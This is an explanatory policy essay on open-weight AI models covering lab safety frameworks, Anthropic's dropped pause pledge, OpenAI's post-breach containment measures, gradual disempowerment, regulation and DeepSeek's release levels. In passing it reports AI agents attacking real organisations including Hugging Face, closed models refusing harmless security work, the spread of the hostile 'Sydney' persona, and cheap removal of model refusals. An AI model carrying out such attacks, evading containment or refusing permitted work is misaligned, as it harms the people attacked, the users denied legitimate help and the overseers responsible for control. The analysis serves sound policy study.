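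Google does mention open weights when discussing security against theft. It can accept less than its recommended security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", or if its security matches that of similar models. Read literally, the second exception could matter for closed models too, because almost any security matches that of a model whose weights are already public.

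Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy used to include this commitment and set out the safeguards required at each level of ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

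Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the new approach as matching competitors' safety efforts and publishing regular risk reports. It also repeats a remark to *TIME* by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic published version 3.1 in April and described its two changes to the text as minor.

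People still dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied on the LessWrong copy of the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification, but not wrong.

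Even if the policy always allowed for this, Anthropic is the only one of the three companies known to have lowered a commitment because of its rivals. But neither Kaplan's remark nor the company's statement refers specifically to open models. Open models trailed the best closed ones by several months in early 2026, so the competitors "blazing ahead" were more likely OpenAI and Google than Moonshot or DeepSeek.

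| Company | What rivals' conduct can change | Does it mention open models? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards that High and Critical models need | No, only other frontier developers | None |
| Google DeepMind | How much remaining risk is acceptable | "Publicly available models"; open weights only in the security rules | None |
| Anthropic | The commitment to pause, now removed | Not in its public explanations | Arguably, in February 2026 |

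It is also unclear whether any open model meets OpenAI's conditions. To count as High in hacking, a model has to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws. Kimi K3 fell short in government tests, where it could take over only small, weakly defended networks. The agents in the ARTEX attacks, however, got into real organisations, though a person chose the targets.

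A closed provider may be right to loosen a safeguard when an open model already does what the safeguard blocks, since refusing may then protect nobody and obstruct defenders. David Sacks made this argument after the Hugging Face attack, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that he also cited a developer's claim that K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody seems to have verified that claim.

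Open models can catch up quickly on some tasks, according to Lawfare. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Independent testers found it competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. This is a problem for Sacks's argument, because two models can accept the same request and give very different amounts of help. In the Chrome tests, K3 attempted the attacks but got much less far than the best closed models. A filter on those closed models would still have withheld help that K3 couldn't provide.

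### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Eleven days later, Reddit users asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether his company would publish weights too. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in previous years. At the end of March he announced an open-weight model, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

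R1 therefore probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI gave other reasons. It said open models would help smaller organisations and emerging markets that couldn't easily use closed ones, and that it wanted people to build on American technology shaped by democratic values. It also had a commercial reason, which it had less cause to advertise. If customers were going to run an open model anyway, OpenAI would benefit if they ran one of its own and bought its closed models for harder work.

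OpenAI tested gpt-oss more strictly than it would have tested a closed model. Under its framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new safety review, and OpenAI suggests that testers fine-tune any model whose weights it will release. In July 2025 Altman postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back.

OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. If gpt-oss had reached the High level in testing, the company would have had to choose between publishing it and keeping the safeguards its own policy required. The pressure to publish also affects companies differently. Meta and Alibaba, which had built their reputations on open models, each kept a leading model closed in 2026.

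### Tighter rules in 2026

Closed providers mostly tightened their safeguards in 2026. In April, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber, a tool that can find and exploit software flaws, to defenders who submitted their credentials and explained their plans. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026), Altman had criticised Anthropic for restricting its Mythos model in the same way. In June, the US government imposed its export controls on Fable and Mythos. Forlini reports that it also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI could offer assurances about the model's guardrails. Anthropic then brought Fable back with a stricter classifier, even though it flagged more harmless work.

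OpenAI tightened its security in August, a likely time for closed providers to loosen their safeguards if open models were forcing them to. Kimi K3 had come out in mid-July, in the same week that Hugging Face complained publicly about refusals. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research systems, or using tools that could reach the internet, until it had secured each kind of work. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

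After OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, the company announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It confirmed them on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, it paused many kinds of work on Astra but let those that met its new security requirements continue. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI would also revise the framework, so its clause about rivals may change. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards, including sandboxes for research, closer monitoring of models used inside the company and protections against misuse after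 release.

A company cutting safety to compete with cheap open models would hardly have accepted these delays. But the delays are much weaker evidence about refusals, because the pauses and sandboxes were meant to contain models inside OpenAI, and customers don't encounter them. A company could lock down its training and still answer more of its customers' questions about hacking. OpenAI does lean towards wider access in cybersecurity. In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects unrestricted release but also opposes confining advanced hacking abilities to a few selected organisations.

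The government's demands and OpenAI's accident were also unusually strong reasons to tighten safeguards. Open models may have been pressing closed providers to loosen them at the same time, but too weakly for the effect to be visible.

### Open models or closed rivals?

Competition among closed providers could explain much of what looks like pressure from open models. A business can switch from Anthropic to OpenAI more easily than it can set up its own server to run an open model, and it gets a stronger model than any open one. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge fit this explanation well, since a company that stops training falls behind its closest competitor.

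Competition from other closed providers is a weaker reason to loosen refusals. The first providers Hugging Face tried blocked its work, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused requests from DeepLearning.AI's team. If all the closed providers refuse the same work, switching between them doesn't help, but the customer can turn to an open model. Open models therefore probably put the most pressure on customer-facing rules, while closed rivals have more influence on how fast companies train new models.

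Regular tests could help to separate the effect of open models from that of competition between closed providers. Researchers could send every closed model the same harmless security and biology requests each week and record how many it refused. Suppose one model refused 20% of each at first. Then a developer released an open model that was good at security but poor at biology, and three months later the closed model refused 12% of the security requests and 17% of the biology ones. Competition from a closed rival, or something else that affected both subjects, could account for a 3-point drop in each. The open model might explain the other 5 points in security, unless a closed rival had also become much better at security during those months.

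The tests would also have to include harmful requests. If a provider refuses fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones, it has improved its filter without loosening its safeguards.

Customer data would show whether refusals cost providers money. A service such as OpenRouter could check how often a developer who gets a refusal from a closed model sends the same request to an open one. Only the providers know how many customers cancel over refusals and how many of those had been asking for anything dangerous, which is the number the refusal example depends on.

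The companies' own records would be the most direct evidence, because they might show which rival a safety team had in mind when it changed a rule. Outsiders may soon be able to see some of them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safeguards, monitoring and model alignment from inside the company. They could report why a safeguard changed, as well as whether it works, if OpenAI lets them.

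## Do open weights protect people's influence as AI takes over more work?

A company that can switch to an open model has more bargaining power with its AI provider. But this may not help its employees, just as a government's switch to an open model may not help the people it governs. Whether open weights protect these people's influence depends on why companies and governments listen to them.

### Why institutions serve people

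*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. People also steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the researchers think the dependence may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy coffee because others grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyers earn wages too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI might compete with people in nearly all mental work. If it did, most people would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their spending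 power as consumers.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues credit that need with helping to turn both into democracies within two generations. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruined its believers eventually ran out of people to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that harms everybody.

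People could lose their influence even if no AI seeks power. Companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with rivals. Attempts to protect people can also backfire. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way and might die out. They propose some ways to slow the process but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

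### Everyone, or nearly everyone?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but expects a different outcome. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies, land and machines. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. Power would therefore concentrate among owners, executives and officials. The paper also doubts that the few people running the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

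Kulveit answered in the comments that a state has to enforce both property rights and taxes, so relying on them means relying even more on the state. He also doubted that people with formal power keep real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and execution, not gradual drift.

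David Duvenaud, a co-author of the original paper, offers a better comparison in an interview with Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. This weakens the claim that today's owners will keep their position, though the aristocrats lost out to other people rather than to AI.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls, or stays bad at some kinds of work, institutions will still need people to do that work.

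Open weights matter more if the critic is right, because they could help stop a few people from holding all the strong models. They would do much less to protect people's influence if every institution stopped needing people.

### The argument from exit

The case for open weights as a protection can be set out in three steps:

1. People have influence over an organisation if they can credibly leave it.
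2. Open weights let people credibly leave the companies that run closed models.
3. So open weights protect people's influence as AI takes over more work.

Being able to leave an organisation gives people influence only if the organisation would lose something when they left. OpenAI has a reason to listen to its customers because it loses their payments when they leave, but an army that no longer needs recruits loses nothing when someone refuses to enlist. Open weights give large companies a good way to leave closed providers, and small companies that rent open models from a host a fairly good one, but they are a poor alternative for anyone who needs the newest models.

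Both claims concern people's influence over AI companies, so even if they were true, they would not establish the conclusion, which is about influence in general. Someone who replaces ChatGPT with a downloaded model still relies on AI, and their employer and government may too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's staff do work worth 100 a day. The firm then gives work worth 70 to an AI model and lets go of the staff who did it.

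| How the firm works | Daily loss if the staff strike | Daily loss if an AI provider cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do everything | 100 | 0 |
| Staff do 30, a rented closed model does 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Staff do 30, the firm's own open model does 70 | 30 | 0 |

When a firm uses a closed AI model to do its staff's work, most of the staff's power over the firm passes to the AI provider. If the model is open, the provider doesn't gain that power, but the staff are no better off. The firm becomes more independent because fewer outsiders can hurt it. This is good for the public if the provider would have abused its position, and bad if the provider's rules would have restrained the firm.

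### The economy

Workers can use open models too, and programmers are the clearest case. According to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, may be teaching the provider's model to do their job. The cheapest access to the best agents is usually a monthly subscription that only works through the company's own tool. That tool captures programmers' requests, their corrections and how they track down errors, all of which are valuable for training. Connecting an independent tool to the same model costs several times more.

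Programmers can avoid having their work recorded by using an open model with an open tool, either on their own machines or through a host that promises not to keep records. This has become more practical now that open models can do many everyday coding tasks. But it mainly protects people who work for themselves, because an employer can still record its programmers and use the records to retrain its own copy of an open model. Open release also makes AI cheaper, which probably leads some firms to replace workers sooner.

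According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still have jobs. Who chooses the assistant matters at this stage, because a translator or accountant can pick an open model that suits her and keep it, whereas a closed provider can change its model without asking her.

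Open weights let people use a model but give them no share in the profits from AI. Downloading Kimi K3, for example, would not make someone an owner of Moonshot. The critic's hope that people will live on investments therefore depends on who owns the companies and data centres, which publishing weights doesn't change. A commenter defending Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

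### The state

A citizen could use an open model to check an official decision or draft an appeal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep up with faster, more complex institutions. A delegate is more trustworthy if the government can't pressure a company to change it, so it helps to run the model on the citizen's own machine or with a host abroad.

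Governments can use the same models to reduce their need for people. A government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken both checks. Automation could also remove a third check, the discretion officials use when they apply the law.

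Open weights can make a state more independent without giving its people more influence over it. Oil has long paid for much of the United Arab Emirates' government, and the country now has its own reasoning model, K2-Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the copies the UAE already holds. If the government later used such a model to replace officials, it would need its population even less, and no foreign supplier could withdraw the model in protest. K2-Think is far from able to run a ministry, and there is no evidence that it has replaced anyone.

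A closed supplier is an unreliable check on a government. It might willingly sell to that government, or its home government might order it to. Still, a supplier with rules can sometimes refuse, and its staff can object. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model needs only enough engineers willing to run it.

### Culture

Critics and defenders of the disempowerment argument disagree most sharply about culture. One critic thinks people will keep control as long as they have the money, because they will decide which songs, films and chatbots succeed. The critic also expects that people who choose harmful ones will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture also determines what people want. His example is anonymous accounts on X, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence the views of Elon Musk,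 the richest man in the world.

Open weights let many more people produce culture with AI. A group that dislikes the values of the large chatbots can make its own, and no provider can stop it. Another commenter on the critic's post suggested that this could matter even if such groups were tiny. If there is a limit to how engaging a video or essay can be, groups with 1% of the AI systems might make content about as engaging as everyone else's, and audiences could then choose the message they preferred. Extremists and sellers of fake cures would have the same advantage.

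The many versions of open models may also be less varied than they look. Llama and Qwen account for more than half of the base models that national AI projects have named, and the slant in a base model can survive further training. A country that builds a chatbot on one of these models may pass on another society's assumptions in its own language.

Behaviour can spread from one AI model to others through training data, as the case of "Sydney" shows. Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney in early 2023, and it could be moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, start behaving the same way after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually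 adjust their public chatbots to prevent this. Meta could do so for its own service, but it can't adjust the copies of Llama that other people hold.

Sydney has done little harm, and a researcher may learn more from a copy that still has the behaviour than from one that hides it. The same permanence would matter more with a more harmful pattern, which people would have to learn to recognise themselves. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce new patterns faster than societies learn to resist them.

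### One strong model or many?

Perhaps the best argument for open weights is that leaving the only strong models with one company or government could be worse. A company in that position could choose who used the models and on what terms, shape what billions of people read, and keep the best version for itself. Outsiders would struggle to check its claims. A government could also use the models to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Whoever held that much power could block later attempts to take it away. Rival governments, opposition parties and newspapers with comparable models would at least have the means to notice and resist.

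*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes a camp that sees this consolidation as the greatest existential risk. The critic's estimate partly supports that view, since he considers extreme concentration of power far more likely than everyone losing power.

How well open models protect people's influence depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years, which limits the risk of a dangerous open model taking over. But an abusive company with that lead and far more chips could also outmatch people running older models, even if they had millions of copies. Open models are therefore better at preventing a monopoly on useful AI than on the most powerful AI.

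Critics of open weights reply that restraint is harder to maintain when more people hold a model. Suppose a model could help one person cause a catastrophe, and everyone who holds it has promised not to use it that way. If each of n holders independently keeps the promise with probability q, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. With q at 99%, that is 98% for two holders, 82% for 20 and 13% for 200. Real holders influence one another, and a single breach is often harmless. But for a weapon that needs only one user, adding holders weakens the agreement even if nearly all of them are responsible.

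Gradual disempowerment poses the same difficulty more slowly. The critic thinks leaders could agree to keep people in charge because there would be so few of them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he also tries to make the best case against himself, imagining about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of firms adapting their models. In that scenario, anyone who removes human oversight gains an advantage and others follow, which makes agreement much harder. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect companies and countries to have strong reasons to evade them. A company that can run its own model can evade them more easily than one whose provider would have to help.

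The two dangers also differ in how reversible they are. A government could later order a company to share a closed model, unless the company had grown too powerful to compel, but nobody could take back a model that had spread too widely. This favours publishing models while they add little danger, and being cautious once any single holder could do irreparable harm. It doesn't show that leaving such a model with one company is safe. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate, and add that releasing only weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated.

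### Use and development

Influence over AI could mean a say in how people use a model or in what developers build next. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) divide the "democratisation" of AI into development, use, profits and governance. They think open release helps development most directly, because outsiders can study and change a model, but most of this work adapts existing models to new purposes. They expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from large laboratories with enough money, chips, data and skilled staff. The computing power to train a new model then cost $10 million to $100 million, and forecasts put it at $1 billion to $10 billion within a few years.

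People who start from published weights come in after the developer has made the main choices, such as what data to train on. The developer can also add their improvements to its own products and hire programmers who already know its tools. Profits do spread somewhat, since users can earn money with an open model without paying its developer a share. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that advocates expect openness to transfer technology to more users, while critics call it "open washing" that cements the power of leading firms.

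Seger and colleagues find that open weights have the smallest effect on governance, meaning decisions about how AI is built, used and regulated. The company still decides whether to publish a model. A Brazilian hospital that downloads Llama can decide how to use it, but has no say in whether Meta releases another model or how Meta trains it. Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public influence through means such as citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation by democratic governments.

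Control over AI development has spread since 2023, but mostly to more companies. In 2023, Meta was the most vocal large company in favour of open release. The strongest open models now come from Moonshot and other Chinese developers, so users have more suppliers. Some governments have also trained models from scratch, though none is among the strongest. The public has little more say over what the leading developers build than it had in 2023.

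### Public institutions

Tan and colleagues have argued since 2025 that open models need public institutions if they are to serve everyone. Weights are not usable until someone supplies computers, further training and software. Usage data is also scattered among the people who run open models, so the developers of those models learn less from users than closed companies do. The researchers want public money to fund running and adapting models as well as training them, and they want hosts to be accountable to the public.

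Several countries have tried parts of this. Sweden's GPT-SW3 is a model for the Nordic languages, trained mainly with public resources. Switzerland's Apertus reaches users mainly through a nonprofit that pools donated computing power from several countries and offers free access. Twenty European institutions are building OpenEuroLLM, a family of fully open models, with more than 10 million chip-hours on public supercomputers. The 8,192 processors China Telecom used to pretrain a single model would supply that many hours in about 51 days, though the chips differ. Tan and colleagues admit that the results so far are unremarkable next to Qwen or Kimi.

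They also answer the objection that governments run technology projects slowly and let special interests capture them. They cite GPS, the early internet and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as public projects that worked. Asawa and Gonzalez want publicly minded research institutions because policymakers now get most of their expertise from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Such institutions could study frontier models without always publishing the weights. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to nuclear weapons, whose designs stayed secret but which independent scientists understood well enough to warn the public and challenge government policy.

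Public institutions would give people a vote over some AI development, which downloading a model doesn't. But they would also make people depend more on the state. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states may come to need their citizens less, a public model could end up serving the government that funds it rather than the public. Publishing its weights would be a useful precaution, since citizens could keep a copy if the institution stopped serving them.

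Events since then have partly supported the worry that open models depend on private companies. Tan and colleagues cited reports that Meta was turning to closed models after Llama 4. Meta has since published Muse Glimmer, but Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. A public host could protect access to models that companies have already published, but governments would have to pay for training on a much larger scale than Europe has so far to secure new ones.

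## Which rules could keep the benefits and limit the danger?

Governments can regulate open models as well as fund them. A rule can apply to the developer that trains and publishes a model, to the companies that host it or to the people who use it. Rules are harder to enforce after publication, when they have to cover everyone with a copy instead of one developer. They can also make it harder for users to leave a provider by removing models they could have switched to.

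### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based, but it has fewer requirements for open models. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that closed developers must provide to regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify for this exemption. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, so the exemption probably doesn't cover that model.

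The relief also ends when a model poses a "systemic risk", which roughly means that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training run as of October 2026 used about twice the European threshold, so these duties would cover at least one Chinese model if its developer offers it in Europe.

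Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but people who had downloaded an open one would keep their copies. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, the Code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, so it steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

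No US federal law requires anyone to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and the White House later left open models out of the scheme. CAISI tests Chinese open models only after their developers have published them, so any warning to users comes too late to prevent the release.

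Congress has several bills pending, but any that haven't passed by early January will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the party will do about AI and that states may act sooner.

### Bans

Most American proposals for a ban concern the government's own systems. A Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would keep all Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

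In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China proposed going further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees' chairmen also want to bar Chinese AI models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions. Replacing an AI model doesn't require physical work on network equipment, but a company must repeat its testing and retraining.

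These proposals are meant to protect American networks from hidden faults and from dependence on China, and they would do little to limit private users' ability to leave closed providers. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the committees' account of the security risks vague, because any AI system may have faults that ordinary tests miss. He is reassured that the companies the committees questioned already take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, treats everything a model receives, writes or proposes to do as untrusted.

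A ban on private use would be much harder to enforce. Companies routinely modify and rename open models, as Cursor's maker Anysphere did when it built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, and reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are also built on Chinese models. Legislators would have to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, and inspectors would need a way to prove where a model came from if its owner denied it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

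Law-abiding companies would mostly obey a ban, but critics say it would miss criminals. Amodei made this argument in July, and the attacks since then support it. Vapor Panda, the espionage group that used DeepSeek's models, would have ignored an American ban, while Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in, would probably have obeyed it.

A ban on hosting would be easier to enforce because there are only a few large American cloud companies. It would mainly hurt small firms, which rent open models because they can't run them on their own hardware. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees themselves found that no American open model competes with the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want. In the earlier bargaining example, a customer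 whose fallback fell in value from 70 to 10 would pay 50 for the closed service instead of 20.

Officials could also make companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Users would still be free to leave closed providers for open models. According to a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, the plan aims to discourage use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support.

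### Mandatory tests

Gottheimer also wants the government to review powerful models before release, as Amodei does. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, and could take another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer says private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

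A wait of this length would barely reduce users' ability to leave closed providers. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out, and a full 60-day review would have made that 124 days. If closed models had to wait as well, the lag would stay at 64 days, but everyone would get each model about two months later.

The bill lets a developer release a model if the NSA misses its review deadline. This is riskier for open models because nobody could recall one if a late review found a danger. Congress could make open releases wait until the review is complete, but the NSA could then block a release by never finishing.

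A test would also have to cover what other people can turn the model into. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it takes on none of a developer's duties. A lower limit would burden thousands of harmless projects, so it is more practical for the original developer to test a deliberately altered version.

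American law also can't easily make Moonshot send its weights to the NSA before publishing them in Beijing. Congress could bar Hugging Face and other American hosts from carrying untested models. Most American businesses would then do without those models, but attackers could download them from a site abroad.

### Release in tiers

A pass-or-fail test allows only two outcomes, publishing a model or keeping it closed. Özcan and colleagues propose several options in between. Most models would stay fully open. A frontier model above some danger threshold, but with clear scientific value, would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could run experiments on the model without getting its weights.

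One proposal is for AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Institutes in different countries would also need to agree on the thresholds, since developers currently judge the risks of their own models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk in areas such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek released an open model with higher overall benchmark scores and few restrictions. Benchmark scores don't measure that risk, so DeepSeek's model may have been safer, but there was no common standard for checking. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* about the weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, when DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable safety evaluations.

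Restricting downloads works only if every recipient keeps the file safe. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Users can also ignore a licence. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's later open models, although the licence forbade it. Sandboxes are safer because no file leaves the developer, but someone has to pay to run them.

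The restricted tiers also preserve only some of the benefits of open weights. Researchers in a sandbox can look for faults, but they lose the model when its operator closes the sandbox or changes the terms. An approved laboratory can keep its copy but can't build a public service on it. These tiers therefore protect research and outside scrutiny but give ordinary customers no alternative to closed providers. Özcan and colleagues accept that eventually no tier may be safe for the strongest models, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

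The reasoning in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* implies that countries with weaker defences need stricter thresholds. But an open release reaches every country at once, so a threshold that suits a country with good computer security and careful checks on DNA orders would be too loose for many others.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published its own release rules on the evening of 3 December 2026. It reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but described conditions under which it would not publish a model. The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha based on copies other people had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal, so it's unclear whether the policy applies.

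DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company would give a model a separate level in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so it could be at the lowest level for biology and the highest for hacking.

| Level | The model's ability in one area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
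|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | It passes the usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | DeepSeek checks it against fixed "red lines", reduces the risks and gets approval from an internal committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | DeepSeek also documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

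Every model DeepSeek plans to publish would have to be tested without the filters on the company's own service, but press accounts of the policy don't mention tests of retrained versions. At L2, DeepSeek would also consider releasing the model in stages, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

The levels rise as rivals improve. Suppose, with invented scores for hacking, that DeepSeek releases one model in spring and another in autumn:

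| | Best open model | Best closed model | New DeepSeek model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 |
| Autumn | 75 | 95 | 70 | L1 |

The autumn model is more capable than the spring one but gets less scrutiny. If the red line were at 68, the autumn model would have crossed it, but DeepSeek would check for that only at L2 and above. Withholding the model might still prevent some harm, even though anyone can already download one that scores 75, because attackers don't always choose the best open model. The FBI found that ARTEX users relied most on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which would probably be L1 for hacking because stronger open models exist.

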